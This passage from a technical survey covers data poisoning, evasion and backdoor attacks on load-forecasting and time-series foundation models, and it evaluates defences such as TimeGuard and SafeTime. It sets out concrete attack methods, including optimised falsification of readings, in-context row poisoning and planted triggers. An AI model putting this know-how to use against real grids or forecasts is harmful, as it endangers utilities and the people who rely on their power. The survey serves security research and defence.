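The simulated adversary in these experiments has extraordinary access, often to more than 40% of the loads, but uses it poorly. Luo and colleagues raised 70% of the loads by 50% on average and varied only the standard deviation of the increases. When they reduced it from 150 percentage points to 25, the MAPE rose from 6.8% to 31.8% for L1 and from 6.6% to 28.3% for the weighted method, while the error for least squares stayed at about 32%. An adversary who wanted to defeat a robust fit would therefore make the changes consistent, which takes no more access or knowledge.

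If every altered load were changed by the same percentage, no method could recover the true loads from the recorded loads alone. Raising 70% of the loads by 50% gives the same table as starting with true loads that are all 50% higher and cutting the other 30% by a third. The good results at 70% therefore depend on the changes being random.

Random selection also wastes changes on hours the adversary does not care about. Suppose, to simplify, that the model predicts the average load in each of 100 equally large groups of similar hours. Raising the load in a random 30% of the table's records by 50% raises the forecast for the hottest group by 15%. Raising every load in that group by 15% has the same effect on its forecast, but alters only 1% of the table and changes each altered record much less.

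Random changes are easy to see. A load that jumps by 50% for one hour, for example, would fail a basic comparison with the hours around it. Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, also tested ramping attacks, in which a multiplier rises and falls gradually. They modified Huber's method to give less weight to a fixed share of the records, those with the largest residuals, and report much lower errors than with the classic version when the changes were large or numerous. They list as a limitation that they tested only two attack patterns.

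Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, consider a more realistic adversary. They derived a formula that estimates the refitted linear regression after each round of poisoning without retraining, which makes it practical to try many changes. Their search includes simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set of changes to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. They then used the attack on linear regression to construct one for other models, such as neural networks. They report that the poison corrupted forecasts on the 2012 competition data even with outlier detection in place.

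Luo, Jiao, Song and their colleagues tested their robust load models on random or ramping changes, not on changes found by a search of this kind. Their results show how well a model tolerates gross errors in its historical data. An attacker with the same access who chose the changes deliberately could do at least as much damage. If the utility screens its data first, the results may overstate the harm from crude changes, since screening would remove many of them.

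The vanilla model also leaves out the effect described at the start, because its predictors don't include past loads. Jiao and colleagues note that time series models are better suited to short-term forecasts and deserve study. For example, suppose hourly load averages 5,000 MW with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and a first-order autoregression with a constant has a true coefficient of 0.9. Raising a random 30% of past loads by 50% lifts the recorded average by 15% but cuts the fitted coefficient to about 0.44, because the scattered increases act like isolated spikes.

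| Current load, correctly measured | Clean forecast for the next hour | Poisoned forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 MW | 3,200 MW | 4,500 MW |
| 5,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 5,400 MW |
| 7,000 MW | 6,800 MW | 6,300 MW |

In the vanilla model, this attack raises every forecast by 15%. In the autoregression, it lowers the forecast by about 500 MW when demand is high. Raising past loads can therefore also leave a utility short of electricity at the peak.

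## Altered data that a fixed model reads when it predicts

In the last example, the utility measured the current load correctly, but its model's coefficients were wrong. An adversary can also leave the coefficients alone and falsify the current load reading. The false reading changes the forecast immediately, without a refit, and the damage ends when the model stops reading it.

### Steering a forecast several days ahead

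Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out the best way to choose such changes. The forecasting model is fixed and the adversary knows its coefficients, so the attack would count as evasion under the NIST taxonomy described earlier, despite the paper's title.

Their example forecasts each day from the two days before it:

xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₂

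If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster then treats 0.4 as Wednesday's value to get −1 for Thursday, and repeats the step to get −0.74 for Friday.

If an adversary adds 1 to Tuesday's value, Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.5. Thursday's forecast gains 0.25 from the higher Wednesday forecast but loses 0.6 from Tuesday's altered value, so it falls by 0.35. Friday's forecast falls by 0.475, with 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 coming from the lower Thursday forecast and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the higher Wednesday forecast.

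| | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean forecast | 0.4 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Effect of adding 1 to Monday | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.21 |
| Effect of adding 1 to Tuesday | +0.5 | −0.35 | −0.475 |

The model is linear, so the effects of several changes add up. Write them as a matrix M, with one row per forecast day and one column per altered day. If δ lists the changes and d lists the shifts the adversary wants, the adversary chooses δ to minimise

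(Mδ − d)ᵀW(Mδ − d)

where W holds the importance of each forecast day. This is a quadratic problem, and standard software can solve it exactly under the usual kinds of budget. It is much easier than the bilevel problems described earlier because the model never refits.

Alfeld and colleagues illustrate the budgets with imagined adversaries. A hacker with a network of infected computers can add up to β fake visits a day to a website's traffic but can't remove real ones, so 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ β. A gas trader with a limited store can only raise past values, and the increases must sum to at most β. A paper mill can raise or lower its own electricity use without a fixed limit, but larger changes cost more, so the objective includes a cost term.

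The budget determines which day to alter. Suppose the adversary wants only to make Friday's forecast as high as possible. If it can change each day's value by 1 in either direction, it should raise Monday and lower Tuesday, which lifts the forecast from −0.74 to −0.055. If the changes may total only 1, it should lower Tuesday by 1, which gives −0.265. If it can only increase values, it should raise only Monday, which gives −0.53.

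Some combinations of forecasts are impossible to produce, however much an adversary alters the records. Friday's forecast always equals 0.5 times Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's, so forecasts of 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday force 4.4 for Friday. An adversary who wants 1, 10 and 10 can get no closer, by total squared error, than about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. Producing 1, 10 and 4.4 is possible, but it would take very conspicuous recorded values of about −14.9 for Monday and −15.8 for Tuesday.

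The researchers fitted a fifth-order model, which reads five past values, to US natural gas prices from 2014 after subtracting the average, and used it to forecast ten days ahead. One adversary wanted the forecast to show peaks of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Each could raise past prices by 0.1 in total but could not lower them.

The adversary who wanted peaks came close to the best result the model allowed on both days. The adversary who wanted dips achieved one on the tenth day but fell short on the fifth. The model could have produced the dip on the fifth day, but the adversary's constraints prevented it. Raising past prices can lower a forecast, just as adding 1 to Tuesday's value in the small example lowers the forecasts for Thursday and Friday.

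An adversary may be able to work out the coefficients from the forecasts. Someone who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model reads two past values, can solve two equations to get the coefficients 0.5 and −0.6. A crude attack can also do well when the budget is small. On the gas prices, the results of a greedy method that altered one day at a time approached the optimum as the budget shrank. But on 1,000 random fifth-order models, the optimal changes clearly beat both the greedy method and the best of 100 random attacks.

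### Committing to one change at a time

The adversary in these examples sees the whole history before falsifying any of it. That assumption fits someone who reports the figures afterwards, but someone who alters data in real time has to choose Monday's change before Tuesday's value exists.

In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2019) treat this as a control problem. Their adversary pushes the real quantity instead of its recorded value, so each push carries over into later values, as the real shocks did in the previous section. The adversary minimises the squared distance between the forecasts and its targets, plus a penalty proportional to the square of each push. If the system is linear and the adversary knows it, working backwards from the last day gives a rule for calculating the best push each day from the values seen so far.

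An adversary who plans ahead can shift a forecast with less effort, measured as the sum of the squared pushes. Suppose a quantity follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, and the adversary wants Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday to be 1 unit higher. If the adversary waits until Tuesday, the quantity must be pushed by 1.25, which has a square of 1.56. Pushing it by 0.61 on Monday and 0.76 on Tuesday gives the same forecast, and the squares sum to 0.95.

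In the black-box version, the adversary first watches for a while without interfering. It fits one linear model to the quantity being forecast and another to the published forecasts. It then uses both models to plan each change and updates them as new values arrive.

Real-time forecasting also constrains the adversary because the model reads the same value more than once. In the weekly example, adding 1 to Tuesday's value raises that evening's forecast for Wednesday by 0.5. A day later, Tuesday's value is the older of the two the model reads, so the forecast for Thursday falls by 0.6. To keep both forecasts too high, the adversary would need two different false values for Tuesday.

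*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises earlier attacks on neural networks for choosing the changes separately for each stretch of history. One time step could then have several false values, which is impractical for anyone tampering with real data. Such attacks may therefore overstate the danger, although the paper reports that consistent changes can still mislead leading models. *INTARG* (2026) makes the adversary more realistic in another way, by altering only a few time steps where the model is confident and the impact is large.

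### False weather forecasts

The hypothetical utility described earlier reads tomorrow's predicted high temperature from the national weather service, and the example assumed that nobody could tamper with that prediction. If an attacker lowered it by 3 degrees, the demand forecast would be 600 MW too low, at 200 MW per degree.

In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) attacked a recurrent neural network, which reads its inputs as a sequence, by altering the temperatures it reads. Their adversary doesn't know the network's parameters but can query it. The adversary gets forecasts with one temperature slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and divides the difference in forecasts by the difference in temperatures to estimate the local slope, which was 200 MW per degree for the utility. After repeating this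 for every temperature, the adversary moves each one by up to a few degrees in the harmful direction.

The researchers then used the false forecasts to schedule power plants in two standard simulated grids. In the smaller grid, which had 14 connection points, the attack often left too little power, so the operator had to cut off some demand.

### Forecasting models trained on many series

A time-series foundation model is trained on a large collection of series from many fields. It can then forecast a new series from its recent history, called the context, without being fitted to that series. An adversary who can't reach the training data can still alter the context.

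In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six time-series foundation models on eight datasets, from electricity use to births. Each model read 128 past values, and the attacks altered between a quarter and all of them, starting with the most recent. The table gives the rise in error as a multiple of the error on unaltered data, averaged over the attack budgets, for the least and most affected datasets. A value of 1 means that the error doubled.

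| Model | White-box attack | Attack using queries only |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | No result | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | No result | 0.05 to 1.11 |

The low white-box figures for TimeMoE understate the damage that an attacker with full access to the model could do. The attack that used only queries did more damage on all eight datasets, and a white-box attacker could have made the same changes. The gradient search failed to find them, probably because TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its parts, which disrupts the gradients.

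The size of the permitted changes is also hard to interpret, because the paper's formula makes the limit proportional to the input's variance rather than its standard deviation. At the largest budget, each step could change by 0.01 (a tenth of a standard deviation) in a series with a standard deviation of 0.1, but by 100 (ten standard deviations) in a series with a standard deviation of 10. Unless the researchers rescaled the data first, the budgets are not comparable across datasets.

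The targeted attacks were better at changing the whole forecast, for instance by reversing its trend, than at changing a few chosen steps. The most recent values had the most influence. A longer context improved accuracy on clean data but gave the adversary more values to alter. When the attack altered half of the values, extending the context from 128 to 512 raised the error more than sevenfold.

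Vulnerability also depends on the series. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested another type of neural network with altered histories that had to get past a detector. The average error rose almost sixfold on San Francisco traffic, by 14% on river flow and by 0.3% on US births. Training the model on attacked examples reduced the traffic error under attack only slightly, from 0.069 to 0.065.

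### One altered row in a table

Other models take a table as context. Each row contains the predictors and response for a known case, and the model uses these rows to predict the response for a new case without changing its parameters. An ordinary regression could also predict from the table by refitting to it for every prediction.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved how fragile this can be in a simple case. They studied a linear transformer with one layer, a stripped-down version of the networks behind language models, trained on many linear regression problems. For a new case x₀ and a context of n rows, it predicts

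(1/n) × (y₁x₁ᵀWx₀ + y₂x₂ᵀWx₀ + … + yₙxₙᵀWx₀)

where training has fixed the matrix W. As in OLS, the prediction is a weighted sum of the responses, and the weights don't depend on the responses. An adversary who controls one row can therefore choose any prediction and solve for the false response that produces it.

Suppose W is 1 and the context has four rows on the line y = 2x, two at x = 1 and two at x = −1. The prediction at x = 1 is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. The adversary can force a prediction of 10 by changing one of the responses at x = 1 to 34. If the context had 40 such rows, the false response would have to be 322.

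The theorem covers two kinds of attack. The adversary can give the false row ordinary, randomly drawn predictors and solve for the response, or pick any nonzero response and solve for the predictors. In both cases, the solved values can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore implies that the linear transformer has the same breakdown point as OLS, 1/n, but it doesn't show that a plausible row can force any prediction.

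The researchers also attacked larger transformers, built like the language model GPT-2, on problems with 20 predictors and 40 rows. Altering the predictors of one row was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the adversary's target. An adversary who altered only responses usually had to change several rows. A longer context helped protect the model if the adversary controlled a fixed number of rows, but not if it controlled a fixed share, just as collecting more data doesn't protect an average when a fixed share of the data is altered.

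Training on attacked examples made these transformers much more robust. Some models trained against three altered rows could withstand seven, and they lost little accuracy when the training attacks altered predictors. Anwar and colleagues caution that linear regression is a simple task and the result may not carry over to harder ones.

Attacks designed for one large transformer often failed to produce the target prediction in another that differed only in its random starting point. Attacks designed for the one-layer model also missed their targets in the larger ones but still caused large errors. A black-box adversary who designs attacks on a substitute model may therefore be able to cause a large error in a prediction without controlling its value.

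### One false copy of the case being predicted

Tabular foundation models apply the same idea to real tables, usually after training on large numbers of artificial tables. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested two current models, TabICL and TabPFN, in October and November 2026. The study covers classification with two categories, so it measures how often a predicted category flips, not how far a predicted number moves.

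In this simple attack, the adversary knows the predictors of one case, perhaps from having submitted it, and replaces a random row of the context with an exact copy of that case labelled with the wrong category. The tests used 30 datasets, with at most 2,400 rows in each context. One false copy flipped 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies flipped 94% and 97%. Copies with the true category flipped almost none, so the false category caused the damage. The models' performance on other cases hardly changed, so monitoring overall accuracy would miss the attack.

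When models trained in the usual way were given the same altered tables, one false copy flipped 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (another method based on decision trees) and 1.8% for logistic regression.

Each tree in the random forest trains on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and any given row appears in about 63% of the samples. A fully grown tree trained on the false copy will send the identical case to the same endpoint and predict the false category. A majority of the trees, about 63%, therefore vote for the wrong answer. Logistic regression fits a few coefficients to the whole table, so one row in 2,400 barely changes them.

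Suppose a false copy of a house's record lists a price $300,000 above what the clean model predicts. The same arithmetic suggests that in a forest of fully grown regression trees, about 63% of the trees would predict the false price, which would raise the average by about $190,000. In an OLS model with ten coefficients, 2,400 records and average leverage, the formula for an added record gives a rise of about $1,250.

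### What is known about numerical predictions

The corresponding figure for a tabular foundation model is uncertain, because no published experiment seems to have repeated the false-copy test with a numerical response. In the classification test, one false copy received on average 31% of TabPFN's total weight in the cases where the prediction flipped. If a regression model averaged the prices with the same weights, the false copy alone would raise the house's valuation by about $93,000.

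That estimate leaves out an effect on the other rows. In the flipped cases, the genuine rows of the wrong category also gained weight, from 11% without the attack to 45% with it. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, found a similar interaction in regression. In all five public models they tested, with 256 rows of context, the influence of one response changed when another response changed, and this happened on all four datasets. For instance, a house with an unusually high price might have little influence on its own but more if similar houses were also expensive.

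The simple guarantee available for OLS, in which a defender adds up the largest response weights, does not hold here because the weights can change with the attack. Fixed weights are still a useful approximation. They explained a median of 72% of the variation in predictions when the researchers redrew the responses from the same task.

Regression models also have a weakness that classifiers lack. The software standardises the responses before passing them to the model, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, and converts the prediction back afterwards. Adding a false response of 100 to 99 responses with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 raises the standard deviation to 10. The true responses are then almost identical once standardised, and the conversion multiplies any error in the model's output by 10 instead of 1. Nguyen and colleagues held the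 conversion fixed, so their measurements don't capture this effect. A range check on the responses would limit the effect.

Most other evidence concerns random errors or overall accuracy. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that, with at least 5,000 training rows, the model nearly matched the best possible classifier even when 30% of the categories were wrong. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) tests regression models against random noise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Biloš, Wilson and colleagues reversed the categories of the most central rows in the context, and accuracy fell by only about three or four percentage points. These results don't contradict the false-copy test, in which one chosen row in 2,400 was often enough to change one chosen prediction.

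### After the false data has gone

An adversary who can write to the context can often delete the false row afterwards. The evidence an investigator can still find depends on how the model used the data. Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which the operator saves once and reuses, from a live one, which the model reads from a working database at each prediction.

| Where the false data was | After deletion from the source | What an investigator can check |
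|---|---|---|
| Training records | The coefficients stay wrong until the next refit | Whether a refit to the current records gives different coefficients |
| Recent values read by a fixed forecaster | New forecasts are correct | Stored forecasts, or a log of the values read |
| Frozen context | Predictions stay wrong | The saved context, which still contains the row |
| Live context | New predictions are correct | A log of the context, if the operator kept one |

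With a linear forecaster, an analyst can recover the false value from the stored forecasts, even without a log. In the weekly example, adding 1 to Tuesday's value gives forecasts of 0.9 for Wednesday, −1.35 for Thursday and −1.215 for Friday. Thursday's forecast is 0.5 times Wednesday's forecast minus 0.6 times the value read for Tuesday, so that value must have been (0.45 + 1.35)/0.6 = 3. If the archive now shows 2 for Tuesday, someone has changed the value.

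Nobody can reconstruct 2,400 rows of context from a single prediction in this way. Rerunning the prediction on the current table may give a different answer, but honest additions and corrections made since then could also explain the difference. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the context behind each prediction, along with the context's source. Storing only a digital fingerprint of the table would take less space, but it could show only that the table had changed, not which row.

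With a full log, an investigator can remove the rows most similar to the case, one at a time, and repeat the prediction after each removal. If the prediction changes a lot, the removed row is worth checking against its original source. As with the deletion audits described earlier, removing one false row could change little while others remain, so the investigator should also remove similar rows in groups.

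*Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) proposes a defence against altered meter readings for foundation models that forecast energy. A system that automatically overwrites suspicious readings should keep the originals, because they are evidence of any tampering.

Checks before the prediction can stop the simplest attacks. In Alparslan's tests, searching the context for exact duplicates of the case being predicted found every false copy and raised an alarm for 2% of cases without an attack. But changing one predictor slightly would defeat that search. A duplicate with a different response is also weaker evidence of tampering in regression than a duplicate with the opposite category is in classification, because two identical flats can sell for different prices.

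## Triggers planted in the history of a forecasting model

An adversary who can poison a forecasting model's training history, as well as falsify its latest readings, can teach the model a new response to a short pattern called a trigger. The model forecasts normally until the trigger appears in the recent values, then produces a forecast that the adversary chose. Security researchers call this a backdoor. An adversary who can falsify only the latest readings is limited to the responses that the model already has.

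Unlike the corrupted demand histories described earlier, a backdoor can leave forecast errors close to normal until somebody uses it.

Even a linear model can contain one. Suppose a utility forecasts the next hour's demand by extending the latest change, 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁. After readings of 4,700, 4,800, 4,900 and 5,000 MW, it forecasts 5,100. Suppose that poisoning has added the term −2D to the formula, where

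D = yₜ − 3yₜ₋₁ + 3yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃

D is zero whenever the four readings lie on a straight line or a parabola, so the forecast is still 5,100. The adversary then changes each reading by 25 MW, about half a percent, lowering the first and third and raising the second and fourth. D becomes 200 and the forecast drops to 4,775. Without the extra term, the model would have forecast 5,175 from the same altered readings.

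The trigger works because ordinary demand rarely zigzags like this. But real demand is never perfectly smooth, so the extra term would make forecasts somewhat less accurate on ordinary days. Published attacks target neural networks, which can respond to a pattern more selectively.

### One altered stretch in many windows

As in an autoregression, one false value contaminates several training examples. Each example, or window, pairs a stretch of history with the values that followed it, and the next window usually starts one step later. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, give the number of windows that contain at least part of an altered stretch of k steps, when the model reads L steps and forecasts H:

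L + H + k − 1

An adversary could poison a model that reads 12 hours and forecasts the next 12 by writing a four-hour trigger into the series, followed by eight hours of false demand. These 12 altered hours appear in 35 of the model's 24-hour windows. Only one window has the whole trigger in its history and all eight false hours in its forecast target. In each of the next seven windows, the history still contains the whole trigger, but one more hour of false demand moves from the target into the history. In the window after those, the history consists entirely of altered values and the target is genuine.

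Forecasting models are often trained on overlapping windows of a time series, so one altered record can appear in many training examples, whereas an altered image in a classifier's training set is a single example with a single label. The forecasting model's owner therefore can't sort windows cleanly into poisoned and genuine ones, and deleting every affected window may leave almost nothing to train on.

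### Three published attacks

*BACKTIME* (2024) introduced backdoors for models that forecast several series, or channels, together, such as the traffic at hundreds of road sensors. The adversary trains a substitute forecaster and a network that generates triggers, alternating between the two, which is another bilevel problem. The false values immediately follow the trigger and start from the level just before it, so that they fit the local data.

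In the usual setting, poisoning events start at 3% of the time steps and affect 30% of the channels. Each event alters 12 steps, so if no events overlap, the adversary rewrites 36% of the time steps in the attacked channels, or about 11% of all the values in the data. If the events are evenly spaced, every window contains some altered values. To measure how crowded the poisoned series were, Obioma and colleagues shifted false stretches by a whole number of days and found that the new position overlapped another event in the same channel 50% to 72% of the time.

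*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) added a delay between the trigger and the false values, and this delay can differ from channel to channel. The trigger's shape determines where in the forecast the model puts the false values. In the paper's traffic example, a trigger at about 6 p.m. makes the model falsely forecast congestion on a main highway an hour later and on roads around metro stations after a longer delay. As in BackTime, the adversary knows the training data, but the model's owner does the training.

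Both attacks cover forecasts of at most 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 720 steps. It spreads the trigger over several channels and places each piece at the lag where that channel best predicts the one under attack. Compared with BackTime, the forecasts came 57% closer to the planted ones on average, and the error on clean data changed by less than 1%. The attack still worked with 1% of the training windows poisoned.

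In BadTime, the adversary runs the training as well as poisoning the data. The victim uploads its data to an outside platform that the adversary controls, and the adversary changes the training objective to give the poisoned windows more weight. A dishonest data supplier couldn't change the objective, so the results probably overstate what one could achieve.

All three adversaries also need access to the live data, because they have to put the trigger there when they want the false forecast.

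### Measuring a backdoor

Studies of these attacks usually report two mean absolute errors. The clean error compares forecasts with the true values when there is no trigger. The attack error compares forecasts with the planted values when there is one, so a low attack error means the attack worked.

Attack error measures how far a forecast is from the one the adversary planted, so a forecast can have a high attack error and still be wrong. Suppose true demand is 5,000 MW and the adversary planted a forecast of 4,500 MW. A defended model that forecasts 4,950 MW has an attack error of 450 MW and is off by 50 MW. One that forecasts 6,000 MW has an attack error of 1,500 MW, which looks like a better defence, although the forecast is off by 1,000 MW.

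Obioma and colleagues therefore also count how often a triggered forecast is closer to the planted values than to the true ones. Some forecasts land there by chance, so they subtract the same model's rate with the trigger removed and call the difference the implanted effect. They tested two of the attacks on PEMS03, a record of traffic flow in 358 channels, using six types of neural network. These are the averages without any defence:

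| | BackTime | Delayed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Attack error | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| Success rate with the trigger | 79% | 61% |
| Success rate without the trigger | 18% | 37% |
| Implanted effect | 0.61 | 0.24 |

BadTime's results do not belong in this table because they come from much longer forecasts and an adversary who runs the training.

The researchers also put the triggers into models trained on clean data. Averaged over five data sets, BackTime's triggers had an effect of 0.12 on the clean models and 0.64 on the poisoned ones, so most of the effect came from the poisoning. The delayed attack's triggers had an effect of 0.21 on clean models and 0.19 on poisoned ones. In this test, poisoning the history gained the adversary nothing on average, since adding the same trigger to a clean model's live data would have worked as well. Liu and colleagues report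 precise control over the position of the false values, but a low attack error alone doesn't show how much of the model's response was due to the poisoning.

Backdoors can also make a model less accurate on inputs without the trigger. On electricity data, the average error on such inputs was 369 for models trained on clean data and 611 for models poisoned by BackTime. An owner who knew from earlier refits what error to expect would notice this two-thirds increase.

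### Choices to vary in a test

An assessor can plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training series to see whether the model learns it and whether the defence removes it. Testing only the usual setting would be a mistake, as Obioma and colleagues' results for one type of network show:

| Choice | What happened when they changed it |
|---|---|
| Times | With events starting at 1% of time steps instead of 3%, BackTime still succeeded on 51% of weather forecasts |
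| Channels | With a single poisoned channel, the average success rate was between 15% and 54%, depending on the data set |
| Length of the trigger | A trigger of only two steps succeeded on at least 98% of weather and electricity forecasts |
| Timing across channels | When the channels no longer shared the same event times, the implanted effect on PEMS03 fell from 0.81 to 0.08 |

The last row suggests that coordinated access, such as to the database that stores all the channels, is much more dangerous than uncoordinated tampering with the same sensors. The test should also vary the delay between the trigger and the false values, since a defence that looks for them right after the trigger may miss later ones.

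### Recovering triggers from spacecraft models

Sometimes an owner has a finished model but not the data behind its latest update. The European Space Agency built a competition around this problem. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators have to refit models of spacecraft telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends back, as missions and conditions change. Each refit, which a subcontractor may have done, is another chance to poison the model. A learned response may also be harmless, such as a correct reaction to a new sequence of commands, so engineers need to see the pattern that causes it before they can judge it.

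*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition to reconstruct triggers from the behaviour of altered models. Participants received a clean model and 45 altered versions of it, each of which read 400 time steps of three channels and forecast the next 400. The organisers had trained 44 of these versions to repeat the shape of a 75-step trigger in the forecast when the trigger appeared in the input. The other version had no trigger and served as a test for false alarms.

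Teams were scored on the average error of their reconstructed triggers as a share of each trigger's range, with the error for each value capped at 1. Submitting only zeros scored 0.173, because most triggers used only one of the three channels, and half of the 217 teams did no better than this. The organisers' method scored 0.150 and the winner's 0.044.

The winner exploited the fact that these models copy the trigger into their forecasts, so adding the true trigger to a clean history should change the forecast by exactly that trigger. The winning program started with simple shapes such as steps and waves, refined them by gradient descent, and then repeatedly replaced its candidate with the change it caused in the forecast. The program took 13 hours to process the 45 models, while the runner-up's took one hour and scored 0.051.

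This method would fail against a backdoor whose false forecast looks different from its trigger, because the model would no longer return the true trigger unchanged. The participants also knew the trigger's length, which an auditor normally wouldn't. The organisers made the triggers easier to find by usually fine-tuning the model until it responded strongly enough and by discarding triggers it did not learn properly. A supplier of poisoned data doesn't control training, so the competition shows that auditors can recover well-learned triggers of a known kind, but it shows little about weaker ones.

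### Why defences for classifiers fail

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting. With no defence, BackTime had an attack error of 14.2 on PEMS03, averaged over three types of network. Three methods that filter out suspicious windows left it between 14.0 and 15.2. The best of the older defences raised it to 22.4, but needed verified clean data and increased the clean error from 17.6 to 19.0.

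The filters score each window as a whole, although the adversary has altered only some of its channels. If poisoning adds 1 to the suspicion score of 30% of the channels, the window's average rises by 0.3. If only one channel out of 358 is poisoned, the average rises by about 0.003.

Other defences track how quickly a model learns each example, since classifiers often learn poisoned examples unusually early. In forecasting, the training errors on poisoned and clean windows became almost equal within a few passes through the data. The researchers suggest that overlapping windows contribute to this, because many contain only fragments of the planted pattern.

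Methods that inspect inputs at prediction time did little better than guessing. Some also took around 100 times as long as the forecast itself.

### Selecting reliable data by channel

The same researchers propose TimeGuard, a defence that selects trusted windows separately for each channel, so a window with some poisoned channels can still supply training data for its clean ones.

TimeGuard begins with two tests. In the first, a network learns to reconstruct each window's history from its future. Poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct because the planted link runs forwards, from the trigger to the false values, so TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows with the smallest errors. The second test measures how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours. Poisoned windows tend to look alike, so TimeGuard keeps the 20% that resemble their neighbours least. The model first trains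 only on windows that pass both tests. TimeGuard then gradually admits more, up to half of the total, choosing those with small training errors from among the more distinctive ones.

On PEMS03, the defence TimeGuard raised the attack error of BackTime, a poisoning attack, from 14.2 to 39.3 and the clean error from 17.6 to 18.0. When TimeGuard assessed whole windows instead of channels, the attack error fell to 14.9. The researchers also built an attack that made poisoned windows less alike and easier to reconstruct backwards, but the attack error with TimeGuard was still 30.6. Training with TimeGuard took 58% longer than training without a defence.

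### Traces in the planted answers

The defence of Obioma and colleagues, called SafeTime, ignores the trigger and examines the false values that follow it. A model trained on squared error learns the average answer for each kind of history. With enough data, therefore,

shift in the forecast after the trigger = average planted deviation after the trigger

where the deviation is the false value minus the one that would have followed naturally. To make a forecast 500 MW too low, the adversary must plant answers that are 500 MW too low on average. The individual answers can vary as much as the adversary likes, but if the deviations average zero for every history that contains the trigger, the model learns no backdoor.

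SafeTime looks for movements that are unusual for the time of day and tests whether the shapes around them resemble one another more than shapes at the same time on other days do. A morning rush hour passes because it recurs on other days. For channels that fail, SafeTime replaces every training target with an estimate from the channels that pass but leaves the histories unchanged, so any trigger in them now precedes ordinary values. It needs no clean data, but it assumes that the adversary has attacked a minority of the channels and that these can be predicted from the rest.

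On the poisoned series in the main tests, SafeTime flagged 2,759 of the 2,765 attacked channels, along with 124 that nobody had attacked. The results on PEMS03, averaged over six types of network, were:

| | No defence | TimeGuard | SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime: success rate | 79% | 20% | 16% |
| BackTime: clean error | 19.1 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Delayed activation: success rate | 61% | 60% | 32% |
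| Delayed activation: clean error | 19.0 | 19.6 | 18.4 |

TimeGuard barely affected the delayed attack. Its similarity measure gives most weight to the steps around the start of the forecast, so it may overlook false values that appear later. The attack success rates with SafeTime, 16% and 32%, are both lower than the undefended models' rates with no trigger.

The researchers then gave an adversary full knowledge of SafeTime and let it run the defence on each candidate poison. SafeTime still flagged 351 of the 352 attacked channels, missing only an electricity channel. When the adversary poisoned only that channel and restored the other 95 attacked channels to their true values, the implanted effect was 0.57, and SafeTime reduced it only to 0.56. The attack succeeded on just one channel, but that may be enough for someone who wants to distort one particular forecast.

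SafeTime also failed in one test when BackTime attacked half of the electricity channels. It found one of the 160 poisoned channels, and the implanted effect stayed at 0.95. False alarms are a problem when there are few channels to estimate from. On clean weather data with 21 channels, SafeTime flagged eight. Under a different attack on the same data, it wrongly flagged nine channels, and the clean error tripled from 10.1 to 30.3.

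TimeGuard and SafeTime require the owner to control training. An owner who hands training to an outside platform, as in BadTime, can't be sure the platform will use the selected or corrected data. Of the defences Xiang and colleagues tested against BadTime, only further training on half of the original data removed the backdoor almost entirely.

Cleaning the history can't remove a response that the model would have learned from genuine data. One of the six networks, iTransformer, often followed BackTime's triggers even when its training data were clean. When one traffic channel in PEMS03 was poisoned, the attack's success rate against iTransformer was still 54% after SafeTime had corrected the data. The owner of such a model also has to protect the live readings.
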